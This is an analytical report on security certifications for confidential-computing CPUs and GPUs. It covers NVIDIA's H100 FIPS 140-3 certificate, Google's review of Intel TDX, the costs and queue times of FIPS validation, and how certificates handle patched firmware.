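NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, has FIPS 140-3 certificate #5446 at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, a consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation. The announcement is undated, but atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, which lists that laboratory's certificates, dates #5445 to 28 July 2026 and #5461 to 5 August. If NIST numbers certificates in order, it issued #5446 between those dates. The H100 had been in laboratory testing since February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*.

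The difference between Level 1 and Level 2 matters less to a cloud customer than to a company that owns its GPUs. The owner can inspect the tamper-evident seals or coatings that Level 2 requires, but the cloud customer never sees the card and would have to rely on the operator to report a broken seal.

The announcement doesn't specify the module's boundary, firmware version or approved mode, so it is unclear whether the certificate covers the GPU's confidential-computing mode, its encrypted link to the processor or its attestation. Corsec mentions "built-in NVIDIA confidential computing" only in a general description of the H100, which doesn't show what the laboratory tested. A buyer needs the module's security policy, and NVIDIA's technical documents suggest what to look for in it.

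The first thing to check is the cryptographic boundary, which could enclose the entire GPU or only a small security block inside it. The name on the certificate isn't enough to tell which, as with AMD's #4941. The policy should also list the GPU models tested. Corsec mentions only the H100, not the closely related H200.

The validated firmware may be too old for confidential computing. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) required Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to use an H100 or H200 in a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* adds that owners who use version 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the laboratory tested an older version, which is plausible because testing began in early 2024, owners who have updated their GPUs for confidential computing can't go back to the validated firmware.

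The approved mode and the confidential-computing mode are separate settings unless the policy shows otherwise. A GPU could therefore be in its approved mode without being protected from the host, or be protected from the host without being in its approved mode. Besides ordinary operation, the H100 has a confidential mode for one GPU, a "protected PCIe" mode for eight GPUs in one virtual machine, and a developer mode. The developer mode keeps the encryption but leaves performance counters open, which an attacker could use to infer what the GPU is doing. Attestation fails in developer mode, so a customer who checks it will notice.

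Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU's end of the encrypted link has its own encryption engines, which use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. At the other end, the NVIDIA driver encrypts and decrypts in software, inside the confidential virtual machine. If the validated module is the GPU hardware, it does not cover the driver's encryption, so an agency that must use validated cryptography would need a second validated module for the driver.

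AES-GCM also needs a fresh counter value for every message under the same key. Both ends count upwards, and the software is supposed to replace the key before the values run out. NVIDIA doesn't support replacing the key in protected PCIe mode. If the values run out, transfers fail and the application crashes, and the only way to get new keys is to restart the virtual machine. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with administrator access to the server could collect the encrypted traffic and try to break it. An algorithm certificate for AES wouldn't reveal this, because the problem is in how the product uses a sound algorithm.

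In the same mode, Hopper GPUs send data to one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, without encryption, so there is nothing for a FIPS certificate to cover. A customer who trains a large model on eight H100s has to accept that somebody with a suitable probe inside the server could read this traffic.

### Vera and Blackwell

Vera is NVIDIA's own server processor. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module*, Vera's module entered the CMVP's list on 21 August 2026, moved to review on 16 September and was still in review on 6 November, the last day in that record. PSC probably stands for "platform security controller", a small processor that handles keys and secure start-up.

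The Vera module is missing from the list of 24 November. NVIDIA may have received the certificate, withdrawn the module or had its name hidden. A certificate would have been possible but quick. Amazon's Nitro module took 23 days to go from the end of its review to finalization, and the Vera module had at most 18 days to leave the list altogether. Even a certificate would validate only the security controller's cryptography, not the isolation of virtual machines on Vera. The same distinction applies to AMD's processors.

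Neither list shows a module for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. NVIDIA declared single-GPU confidential computing on the Blackwell B200 generally available in August 2025. A Blackwell module could be among the nine hidden entries or already have a certificate.

Blackwell is designed to encrypt NVLink traffic when several GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine, which removes one weakness of the H100. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper described this multi-GPU mode, but customers could not use it in that month's release, which allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. Buyers should therefore compare any certificate with the release notes for the version they run.

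NVIDIA holds a Common Criteria certificate for virtualization software in DRIVE, its computing platform for cars. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records an EAL4+ certificate from the Dutch scheme, valid from 19 February 2026 to 19 February 2031. The certificate is not evidence about data-centre GPUs, though a buyer who searches for "NVIDIA", "virtualization" and "EAL4+" could easily mistake it for that.

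### Why a CPU certificate and a GPU certificate do not add up

Suppose a hospital rents a confidential virtual machine on an AMD EPYC 9654 with an H100 attached, and both chips contain validated modules. The NVIDIA driver encrypts patient records from the virtual machine's memory and places them in a shared buffer. The GPU then fetches, decrypts and processes them. Certificate #4941 covers none of these steps, because its module finishes its work before the virtual machine starts. Certificate #5446 may cover the GPU's decryption. Neither certificate covers the virtual machine's isolation from the hypervisor, which the records' protection depends on throughout.

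Broader certificates would help, but they would not be enough. The driver keeps its copy of the session key in the virtual machine's memory, which only the processor's TEE protects. If the hypervisor breaks into the virtual machine, it can take the key and read everything that passes to and from the GPU, even if the GPU is flawless and certified at the highest level. In 2025, Google discovered a flaw in Intel TDX that let a malicious hypervisor take full control of a confidential virtual machine.

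Evaluators of the GPU would probably assume that the driver runs in a trustworthy virtual machine. Evaluators of the processor might assume that software in the virtual machine accepts only devices it has checked. Both assumptions are reasonable, but somebody has to establish that the finished system satisfies them, and neither evaluation would do so because each covers only the GPU or the processor.

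Attestation also has to connect the processor and the GPU. The customer receives a signed report from each, and must check that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of the encrypted channel. Otherwise a dishonest operator could present a report from a genuine GPU and connect the virtual machine to something else. Evaluating either chip alone can't properly test this connection.

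Blackwell can encrypt the connection between the processor and the GPU instead of using the shared buffer. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this works only if both chips support it and any switch between them can pass on the encrypted traffic. It also moves some of the work from NVIDIA's driver to the processor maker's hardware, so an evaluation of the old arrangement would not apply to the new one.

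NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* reflects this division. It has separate entries for the server, the processor's TEE and the GPU, each with its own configuration and a column for the evidence and its owner. For the server, the evidence is a validation report from the manufacturer or integrator, not a certificate from an independent body. The example also mislabels the processor as an "AMD EPYC 9555 (Genoa)", although the 9555 belongs to the later Turin generation. A buyer who trusted the label would look up certificate #4941, which doesn't list that model.

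Common Criteria has methods for evaluating a product built from certified parts. The laboratory reuses the earlier results and concentrates on how the parts work together. For the hospital's server, AMD and NVIDIA would both have to give the laboratory design information, and the certificate would have to specify the exact versions of the processor firmware, GPU firmware, driver and perhaps the guest operating system. Updating any of them would take the server out of the certified configuration.

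### Why certificates for whole server TEEs are rare

No certificate in the table covers a whole server TEE, probably for several reasons. The first is that there is no suitable protection profile, since GlobalPlatform's is for phones. It is unclear whether anyone is drafting a Common Criteria profile for confidential virtual machines. Without a profile, a vendor could write its own security target, but customers would find it hard to compare the result with a competitor's. The vendor also couldn't apply under the American scheme.

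Server TEEs also change quickly. Intel added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module, the central piece of TDX firmware, between versions 1.0 and 1.5, and version 2.0 already exists. The H100 received its FIPS certificate about a year after NVIDIA released confidential computing on the chip's successor. A vendor may reasonably doubt that customers will still be buying the evaluated version when the certificate arrives.

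Secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle to certification than it seems. Parts of these designs are secret, and Intel did not give even Google the source code of one important TDX component, but evaluation laboratories routinely work with confidential material. NVIDIA's car software, DRIVE OS, is certified at EAL4, which requires access to source code, so secrecy alone is unlikely to prevent NVIDIA from getting a GPU certified.

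Weak demand looks like the best explanation, although the evidence is indirect. FIPS 140 is mandatory for US federal agencies that protect sensitive data with cryptography. Amazon, AMD, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft all had modules in the two queues in late November, many of them for minor components. These companies evidently pay for evaluations when an important customer can't buy without one. If a large government required a Common Criteria certificate for confidential virtual machines, somebody would probably write the profile and the companies would probably get certified.

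### Google's review of Intel TDX

Instead of certificates, vendors often cite security reviews that they carry out with their largest customers. The most detailed recent example is *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026). All five authors work at Google, which rents out confidential virtual machines based on TDX. The review took five months in 2025, according to Intel's account, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026).

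Google concentrated on the TDX module, which sits between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machines and keeps the virtual machines separate. The two large additions in version 1.5 were live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, and partitioning, which allows further virtual machines inside a confidential one. Migration is risky for a TEE because the untrusted hypervisors on both servers handle the transfer. The TDX module has to encrypt everything it hands over and ensure that only one copy of the virtual machine can run at a time.

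Intel supplied documentation and source code. The team read the code, ran automated analysis tools on it and built a toolkit for testing attacks on a real server. They found five vulnerabilities. One allowed a malicious hypervisor to fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and the other four could leak the TDX module's secret memory. Valamehr counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities before the report came out in February 2026, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

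Google used its Gemini models for part of the search, including looking for code vulnerable to Spectre attacks. These attacks exploit the way processors guess what a program will do next and run ahead of it. After a wrong guess, the processor can briefly access secret data and leave traces that an attacker can measure. Gemini examined 97 functions of the TDX module in about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates and many others were wrong. After three days of sorting, the team had 16 suspicious pieces of code. Intel had already protected nine, five were new problems that Intel acknowledged, and the other two were not exploitable on current processors.

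Common Criteria's attack-potential score depends partly on how long an attack takes. The five hours of computing and three days of sorting here fall within a week, which is worth 1 point. An expert with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access adds 6, for a total of 7, which is in the Basic range. Turning such a discovery into a working attack takes longer. If the whole job took two months, the score would be 13, or Enhanced-Basic. As AI shortens the search, the scores of many attacks will fall, and products that passed an evaluation a few years ago might not pass the same one today.

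The report also describes attacks that failed. In one, the team examined whether an attacker could make the TDX module encrypt the same memory page twice with the same key and counter value, which would reveal whether the contents had changed. The attacker would have to advance a counter 2<sup>64</sup> steps. At 512 steps per call and an assumed 10,000 processor cycles per call, this would take about 2,285 years. Descriptions of failed attacks are valuable to a customer because they show what the reviewers tried and why they stopped.

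The exclusions are significant:

- The review left out the helper virtual machine that checks whether the destination server is trustworthy before a migration, because it wasn't ready.
- It left out the component that signs TDX's remote attestation reports.
- MCHECK, which verifies the processor's configuration, was also excluded because Google could not get its source code. Swidowski and colleagues describe its operation as "undocumented, closed source, and complex".
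- The team did not consider side-channel attacks that reveal a virtual machine's pattern of memory access.

Microsoft had already reviewed the same version. According to Bryant's *Intel and Microsoft joint security review of Intel TDX 1.5*, the two companies spent several months reviewing the architecture, design and code before Intel released it, and finished with a joint hackathon. They found a handful of vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed. A Microsoft researcher presented two of them, both of medium severity, at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Google found five more in the production release a year later. Some may have entered the code in the meantime, but the first review probably missed others. A laboratory that spent a few months on TDX would probably have missed some too.

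### How the review compares with a formal evaluation

On the parts it covered, Google's review probably went deeper than an EAL4 evaluation would have. EAL4 evaluators have to examine only a subset of the source code, whereas Google's team worked through the module's interfaces and wrote attacks to confirm what they found. Because they work for a cloud operator, they also know how one could misuse its position.

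A formal evaluation is more complete in other respects, because the laboratory has to give a verdict on every requirement in the security target, including those for manuals, version control and delivery. Google mainly examined the code that had changed since its 2023 review of version 1.0. Its report gives no pass or fail, so each customer has to decide whether TDX is trustworthy enough for their work. A bank could use the report to help make that decision, but couldn't cite it to an auditor as proof that TDX meets a standard.

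Neither Google's review nor a laboratory evaluation is fully independent. Google sells a product that depends on TDX, so it has good reason to find flaws before attackers do, but also some interest in TDX's reputation. Intel's staff gave technical guidance during the review and passed the findings to the responsible teams. The vendor pays the evaluation laboratory, but a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. No equivalent body checked Google's review.

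Google's report is much more open than a typical certification report. It runs to 84 pages and gives technical details of the flaws, while GlobalPlatform's report on the Xuantie TEE gives no such details. Publishing the report makes up for some of the missing oversight, because outside researchers can check Google's reasoning and build on it.

The fixes for these findings are in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the TDX module, depending on the processor, and in all later versions. TDX attestation reports include the module's security version number, so a customer can refuse to send data to a server whose number is too low.

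## How much does certification cost, and how long does it take?

One analyst estimates that a FIPS 140-3 validation can cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. NIST's fees are a small part of the cost. The wait for NIST's reviewers used to be the longest part of the process, but it has become much shorter since 2025.

### What a vendor pays for under FIPS 140-3

The vendor has to prepare its documents, pay a laboratory, pay NIST, and pay again when it updates the module. Only NIST's share has a public price list. These are the fees NIST has charged since January 2025:

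| Submission | Fee | Extra fee for a difficult review |
|---|---|---|
| New module, Level 1 | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| New module, Level 2 | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| New module, Level 3 | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| New module, Level 4 | $19,000 | $4,000 |
| New entropy source | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| Broader update to a validated module | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| Narrower update, such as a fix for a published vulnerability | $2,500 | $1,000 |

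NIST charges the extra fee when a review takes longer because the module is complex or the submission is poor. The Level 1 fee has doubled since October 2019, when it was $8,000.

A chip maker that submits a Level 1 module with its own entropy source, as AMD did for Turin, would pay NIST $21,500 at current prices. Filing one broader update and two vulnerability fixes over the certificate's five years would bring the total to $32,000, or somewhat more if any of the reviews proved difficult.

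Laboratories set their own prices, and NIST tells vendors to ask each one. The $200,000 estimate comes from *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* (Menting, 2025). It covers NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants, but Menting doesn't itemise it. Menting works for ABI Research, which sells market analysis to technology companies. The estimate is for hardware security modules, which normally aim for Level 3 or 4. At Level 3, NIST's basic fee would be less than 9% of $200,000, so nearly all the money goes on the laboratory, consultants and the vendor's own preparation.

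New algorithms can add to the cost. Menting puts the cost of getting quantum-resistant algorithms through NIST's algorithm tests at $100,000 or more, although NIST doesn't charge for the tests. A Level 1 software module should be much cheaper to certify than a hardware security module, because testers don't have to drill into it or check its seals.

Vendors can save money by submitting less. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a slide deck from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, advises them to draw the smallest usable boundary, reuse modules that already have certificates, and consider rebranding a validated library such as OpenSSL. It adds that a larger scope earns no extra credit. This is good advice for a vendor, but it makes a FIPS certificate less useful for judging a whole TEE. It may also help explain why AMD's Genoa module does nothing except check a signature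 at start-up.

### What drives the cost of the other two schemes

Each certification body and laboratory sets its own charges for Common Criteria work. The cost rises with the evaluation level because each level adds documents for the vendor to write and the laboratory to check. The formal proofs at EAL6 and EAL7 need specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

Higher levels also take longer, for the same reason, but too few TEEs hold certificates for an average to mean much. A rough guide for products in general is the Dutch scheme's closing timetable, which left a year between the last applications and the last certificates. The planners evidently thought a year was enough for most evaluations. Google's review of Intel TDX, which took five months and covered only part of the system, is another rough guide.

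Vendors pay GlobalPlatform's fixed fee on top of the laboratory's bill. Leaving the vendor's development procedures out of the evaluation should save paperwork, but the laboratory still needs skilled people to read source code and attack hardware. Delta evaluations and certificates for separate parts reduce the cost of certifying later products, because the laboratory doesn't have to start again.

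A vendor that wants certificates from more than one scheme can reuse some of the work. Lawlor notes that Common Criteria evaluations use FIPS certificates for modules, algorithms and entropy sources.

### From the laboratory to the certificate

In the first stage of a FIPS 140-3 validation, a laboratory tests the algorithms and entropy source, reads the source code, checks how the module behaves, and writes its report. According to Lawlor, the testing itself takes two to four months.

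The module then moves from NIST's testing list to its list of modules in process. There it passes through several stages, and can go back and forth between some of them. The table gives the number of named modules at each stage on 24 November 2026, counted from NIST's list. (It leaves out eight modules whose names NIST withheld.)

| Stage | What is happening | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Recovery | NIST is collecting its fee | 2 |
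| Pending Review | The report is waiting for a reviewer | 12 |
| Review | The CMVP has assigned the report for review | 72 |
| Comment Resolution – Lab | The laboratory and vendor are answering the reviewers' comments | 50 |
| Comment Resolution – CMVP | The reviewers are considering the answers | 20 |
| Pending Resubmission | The laboratory apparently has to send a new version | 15 |
| Finalization | The CMVP is completing the validation | 3 |

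More than a third of these 174 modules (65) seem to have been waiting for the laboratory or the vendor to act. Only 12 were waiting for a reviewer, although people often call the whole list "the NIST queue".

A report can't go to a reviewer until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee, so slow payment processing can delay the review. According to Lawlor, the reviewers were considered essential staff during the US government shutdown in October 2025, but the administrators who process fees were not.

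A report may be "in review" during weeks when nobody is reading it. Geomys, which maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language, wrote in its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) that the module had been in review since 4 December and that the laboratory had heard nothing after eleven weeks. The laboratory said this was not unusual.

### Amazon's Nitro module and NVIDIA's H100

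Amazon's Nitro card security engine spent 377 days on the list of modules in process, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. For 329 of those days, it was waiting for a reviewer. (The record splits the wait into 301 days of "Review Pending" and 28 of "Pending Review", apparently because NIST renamed the stage in March 2026.) The review and comments took the other 48 days.

The table compares it with two other modules that sec-certs followed, Intel's FNIC Control Plane module and the NVIDIA Vera module from the previous section.

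| | Nitro | Intel FNIC | NVIDIA Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the list | 24 May 2025 | 7 June 2025 | 21 August 2026 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 329 days | 250 days | 26 days |
| Review | 25 days | 50 days | At least 51 days |
| Comments | 23 days | 41 days | Not known |
| Reached finalization | 5 June 2026 | 14 May 2026 | Not known |

Vera's wait before review began was less than a tenth as long as Nitro's. The review itself was no faster, at least for these three modules.

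It is unclear when laboratory testing of the H100 began. One copy of NIST's testing list gives February 2024, the month NVIDIA made confidential computing on the H100 generally available, but sec-certs's copy from 14 October 2025 gives 25 August 2025. The laboratory may have withdrawn the module and listed it again, or NVIDIA may have switched to a newer version. On 5 June 2026 the H100 was waiting for a reviewer, and by 5 August it had its certificate.

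Customers could therefore use the H100's confidential mode for almost two and a half years before the GPU had any FIPS certificate. The CMVP was responsible for at most ten months of this, since the H100 was still in the laboratory in mid-October 2025. Within two months of that June list, the CMVP had reviewed the report, dealt with any comments and issued the certificate.

### How the queue grew and then shrank

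Claims of a two-year wait were true once. NIST (2023) warned that the whole process could take that long. A year later the wait for government review alone had reached two years, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, which cites an independent monitoring project. FIPS 140-3 modules faced a wait of 728 days in May 2024, up from 647 the previous October. The CMVP had been accepting them since 2022 and had validated only 19. (Corsec sells help with validations, so long waits are not entirely bad for its business, but anyone could have checked these figures against the public lists.)

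The CMVP's first remedy was the interim certificate. Vendors that had submitted a module before January 2024 could choose a lighter review and receive a certificate valid for two years instead of five. Corsec reports that the CMVP planned to "trust but verify" the laboratories' work. *Final call to submit for interim validation*, by the laboratory atsec, gives 1 December 2024 as the last date for submissions and describes the queue as much improved.

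Lawlor, also from a laboratory, concluded in October 2025 that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened timelines. Figures from that autumn support this conclusion. On 24 September 2025, 236 modules were in process, and the CMVP had issued seven validations in August and September. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme.

On 1 October 2025 the CMVP told laboratories about a second remedy, "focused reviews" of some modules, such as Level 1 software. The CMVP aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and to eliminate it by the middle of 2026. On 12 November, Geomys counted fewer than 40 modules ahead of its own in the queue (*Go and FIPS 140 November update*, 2025). The CMVP began reviewing that module about three weeks later.

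The June counts come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and the September counts come from a sec-certs snapshot taken three months later.

| Date | Modules in process | Named modules waiting for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | Not known |
| 5 June 2026 | 315 | At least 70 |
| 6 September 2026 | 201 | 22 |
| 24 November 2026 | 182 | 12 |

The list was longer in June 2026 than it had been the previous autumn, probably because vendors were hurrying to replace FIPS 140-2 certificates before September. The CMVP therefore missed its mid-year target, but by late November it had nearly met it. Eight of the 12 waiting modules had been at that stage for less than a month, and the other four for 11 to 16 months. Those four are all SK hynix storage drives, which suggests a problem with those submissions, perhaps an unpaid fee, rather than a general delay.

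Certificate numbers also suggest that NIST is issuing certificates faster. It had reached #4941 in January 2025, #5098 in November 2025 and #5470 in August 2026. If NIST numbers certificates in order, it issued about 16 a month from January to November 2025 and about 41 a month from then to August 2026.

Menting's statement in July 2025 that modules waited "close to 2 years before review can begin" was therefore already out of date for new arrivals. The Nitro and Intel modules had joined the queue a few weeks earlier, and both waited less than a year. Modules that arrived in 2026 waited even less. SafeLogic, which sells validated software, submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year, according to its *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Enters CMVP Queue* (2026). By 6 September the module had had its first review and the laboratory was addressing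 comments. The comments were still not settled on 24 November, so the certificate may come slightly later than SafeLogic expected.

Menting's figure of 18 to 30 months for the whole process is harder to dismiss, because it includes preparation and laboratory work. But Lawlor estimated about a year for a typical Level 1 module, even though the queue was longer then.

### What the public lists leave out

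The lists are good evidence of how long the CMVP takes, but poor evidence of how long laboratories take. A module's date on the testing list is when the laboratory listed it, so it doesn't show when work started or how much of the time was spent working on the module. Listing is also optional, and NIST doesn't know when a laboratory will send its report.

Alibaba's cloud cryptography module went on the testing list on 18 August 2025 and was waiting for a reviewer 15 months later, on 22 November 2026, although Lawlor puts actual testing at two to four months. The laboratory may have had other work, or Alibaba may have been fixing faults or writing documents. For a module like this one, the laboratory stage now takes much longer than the wait for a reviewer, so shortening NIST's queue further would make little difference to the vendor.

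The testing list has hardly shortened either, from 246 modules in October 2025 to 226 in November 2026. Some entries may be out of date. For example, IBM's FlashCore Module 4 was on both lists in late November, although the entries could be for different versions.

The fall from 315 to 182 isn't a count of certificates, because a module also leaves the list if its vendor gives up.

### What NIST is automating

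NIST's longer-term answer is to automate part of the work. In April 2026 it published a draft guide, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), written with people from laboratories and vendors, including atsec, Cisco and Amazon. The guide attributes the long waits of recent years to too few staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. Automation mainly addresses the last two.

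Under the new system, a submission works like this:

1. The laboratory's software sends NIST's server a description of the module, including its type and security level.
2. The server returns a list of the test requirements that apply. A pure software module, for instance, doesn't need evidence about tamper seals.
3. The laboratory uploads its evidence in a standard format that a computer can read. This includes test results, findings from the source code and the contents of the security policy.
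4. The server checks immediately whether anything is missing or in the wrong form, and the laboratory can correct it before a reviewer sees the report.

Reviewers currently have to work out which requirements apply, and may not discover that an answer is missing until the report has spent months in the queue. The laboratory then has to reply, and the reviewer has to return to the case. Avoiding even one such round could save weeks.

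People still have to judge whether a submission makes sense. Celi and colleagues give the example of a vendor submitting a network switch as a software module, which would be nonsense even if the form were complete and every field valid. Similarly, a program can confirm that the laboratory has explained how a module erases its keys, but it takes an experienced reviewer to notice that the explanation overlooks a copy of a key.

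The system handles new modules at all four security levels, in hardware and software. It doesn't yet handle updates to validated modules, including security fixes, which Celi and colleagues leave for future work. NIST has been building the tools into its live system during 2026. Comments on the draft closed on 1 June, and NIST is still reviewing them.

Automation has probably contributed little to the fall in the queue so far. In October 2025, when the CMVP had already announced focused reviews, Lawlor described the automation project as a prototype. The new tools were still being added to the live system in April 2026.

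### Is a faster review a weaker one?

Interim certificates do provide less assurance. atsec attributes this to a less rigorous review, and *The NCCoE’s Automation of CMVP*, also by atsec, adds that they don't fully achieve the purpose of certification. They were valid for a shorter period in acknowledgement of this. atsec has an interest here, since it earns money from full validations and helps lead the automation project it recommends as the better solution. Its point still holds, because an interim certificate relies more on a laboratory that the vendor chose and paid.

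NIST argues that automation removes unnecessary work without changing the standard. Celi and colleagues aim to shorten the process while "maintaining and improving assurance levels". This is convincing for the automatic checks, because having a reviewer confirm that a software library has no tamper seals doesn't improve security, and a computer is less likely than a tired person to overlook a blank answer.

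It is less clear how the CMVP will use the time this saves. Reviewers could ask harder questions about each module, or the same small staff could review more modules. The pressure is to review more modules. Celi and colleagues acknowledge that the CMVP is still working out how the new evidence will shape its reviews.

Focused reviews are the most doubtful case because Lawlor's slides don't specify what reviewers leave out, which makes it hard to judge how much assurance is lost. Limiting them to simpler modules such as Level 1 software is sensible, since there is less to get wrong. Reviewers are still raising objections. In late November, 70 modules were in comment resolution, nearly as many as were in review. But the lists don't show whether a comment is about a spelling mistake or a leaked key. A better test would be to compare how many serious flaws researchers later find in modules from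 before and after October 2025, but collecting that evidence will take a few years.

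## What happens to a certificate when the product is patched or broken?

A certificate normally does not cover a patched product until the certification body accepts the new version. The certificate for the vulnerable version, however, often stays valid after a flaw is discovered. Operators may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer, uncertified one.

### Why a certificate names one version

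Evaluators test one build of a product, and their results may not hold for the next, since a fix in one place can break a protection in another. CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a Common Criteria certificate for version 1.0 doesn't apply to version 1.0.1. According to Kvassnes, the certified software for Huawei's iTrustee v5.0 is a single file, `sec_trustedcore.img`, in version 6.1.0. A buyer would have to check that file's version, because the phone's name doesn't change with updates.

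The certificate also depends on the settings the evaluators used. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes how administrators leave the evaluated configuration one reasonable decision at a time, for example by allowing an outdated cipher to support an old client. Nothing warns them when this happens. Patel, a former evaluator at an American laboratory, recommends a command that reports whether a product is still in its evaluated configuration. The `dmidecode` check on AMD servers does something similar, but only for the FIPS module.

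### Common Criteria after a change

Common Criteria calls its rules for changed products "assurance continuity". CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the standard's development board, sets out three routes:

| | Maintenance | Re-evaluation | Re-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What has changed** | The product, in a minor way | The product, in a major way | Only the known attacks |
| **Who does the work** | The vendor, with a laboratory only if the development process has changed | A laboratory, which reuses earlier results where it can | The original laboratory, which updates its vulnerability analysis |
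| **Result** | The new version joins the certificate's public listing | A new certificate | A report, and sometimes a change to the certificate's validity |

To maintain a certificate after a change to the product, the vendor writes an impact analysis report, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. A change to hundreds of files can be minor if it doesn't affect the evaluators' conclusions, and even a change to one small part can be major.

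CCDB gives the example of a product evaluated at EAL1, where the evaluators never received the source code. Changing that code doesn't affect their evidence, so the change is minor. At EAL4, the evaluators would have received the code, so the same change would alter their evidence. A deeper evaluation can therefore make later patches harder to certify.

Bug fixes can fall into either category, so the certification body has to judge each one. atsec's *A multi level model for common criteria certificate maintenance* describes the extreme cases as easy to classify and the ones in between as very difficult. The process works for small patches. In 2025, for example, the American scheme, CCEVS, approved maintenance that moved CertAgent/Dhuma's certificate from version 8.0 patch level 0.3 to patch level 0.4.

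Maintenance establishes only that the vendor's change did no harm. It provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation, so a version added to the listing last month may rely on a vulnerability analysis several years old.

Re-assessment is meant to fill this gap, but under the international rules the certificate's holder decides whether to request it. If the product passes and the holder agrees to publish the report, the certificate lasts longer. If the product fails and the holder refuses to publish, the certificate moves to the archive. If the holder publishes a failed result, the certificate keeps its original validity, and the public learns the lower AVA_VAN level that the product reached. A buyer could easily miss this lower level because the certificate still looks valid.

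The 2021 rules generally limited maintenance to two years after certification. That limit probably no longer applies, since IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* (2023) lists "the abolition of certificate validity for maintenance" among the changes in version 3.0 of the rules. Sweden's certification body now follows version 3.1, from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025). In Japan, IPA accepts applications until three months before the certificate expires.

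Another approach is to evaluate the vendor's patching process in advance. TS 9569 (ISO, 2023) extends Common Criteria for this purpose. It doesn't require tests of the final product, so meeting its requirements is evidence that the process is sound, but not that a particular patch works.

### The EUCC, GlobalPlatform and FIPS

The EUCC puts more duties on the vendor after certification. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, the certificate holder has to analyse vulnerabilities that may affect the product. If a vulnerability is likely to affect its conformity, the holder reports it and proposes a remedy to the certification body, which reviews the certificate.

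The regulation also lets a vendor include a patching mechanism in the certification. The vendor can use it for patches outside the target of evaluation, for minor changes agreed in advance, and for confirmed vulnerabilities with critical effects. This comes closest to resolving the conflict between patched and certified versions, at least for the most dangerous flaws. Other major changes still need a new evaluation.

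GlobalPlatform's delta evaluation has much the same purpose as a Common Criteria re-evaluation. If a known weakness remains, the buyer can at least see from a restricted certificate that there is a problem.

Under FIPS 140-3, the vendor asks a laboratory to submit the patched module as an update. Until the CMVP accepts it, only the old version is validated, even if the patched one is safer.

### Certified firmware or patched firmware?

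One example is CVE-2025-54510, an SEV-SNP flaw in EPYC 9005 servers that AMD described in a bulletin. It appears to be the flaw behind Fabricked, an attack that, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, bypasses SEV-SNP's protections by manipulating how the chip routes data during startup. Attestation reports show a value of 5 or more for patched servers and 4 for vulnerable ones.

Suppose a cloud company had a Common Criteria certificate for SEV-SNP on these servers, and the evaluators had tested the firmware that gives 4. (This certificate is invented.) Two customers want to rent the same server:

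- A hospital has read AMD's bulletin. Its attestation policy refuses any server that gives less than 5.
- A ministry may use only certified products. Its policy accepts only the certified firmware, which gives 4.

No server can satisfy both policies. The company could keep some servers on each version, but the ministry's data would then sit on machines with a published flaw. If it instead patched every server and applied for maintenance or re-evaluation, the ministry would need an exception or have to wait. Many operators face this choice because, as Patel observes, certification bodies can't process changes as fast as attackers exploit flaws.

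Patching is almost certainly the better option. The certificate was evidence that SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine from its host, but the bulletin shows that the certified version may not do so. The ministry could avoid the problem by writing its rule to require either a certified version or a later one that fixes a published flaw. It would then have to rely on the vendor's claims about the patch until the certification body had examined it.

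The conflict may not arise with AMD's real certificates, because they cover so little. CVE-2023-20584, another SEV-SNP flaw, can let an attacker who controls the hypervisor bypass memory-ownership checks and corrupt a virtual machine's data. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2023-20584* rates its severity 5.3 out of 10 and lists the EPYC 9654 as affected. The same processor is on FIPS certificate #4941, whose module only checks a signature at start-up. If AMD's fix leaves that module unchanged, the certificate applies equally to patched and vulnerable servers, and an auditor couldn't use it to tell them apart.

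Attestation policies can also be too lenient. On Intel servers, a customer's software checks the attestation report against an Intel-signed list of security updates and insecure versions. Intel keeps several editions of this list valid at once. According to *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), they used to differ by at most six weeks. But after the security updates of 12 March 2024, Intel kept an outdated list valid for up to six months, and after those of 12 November 2024, it planned to do so for twelve.

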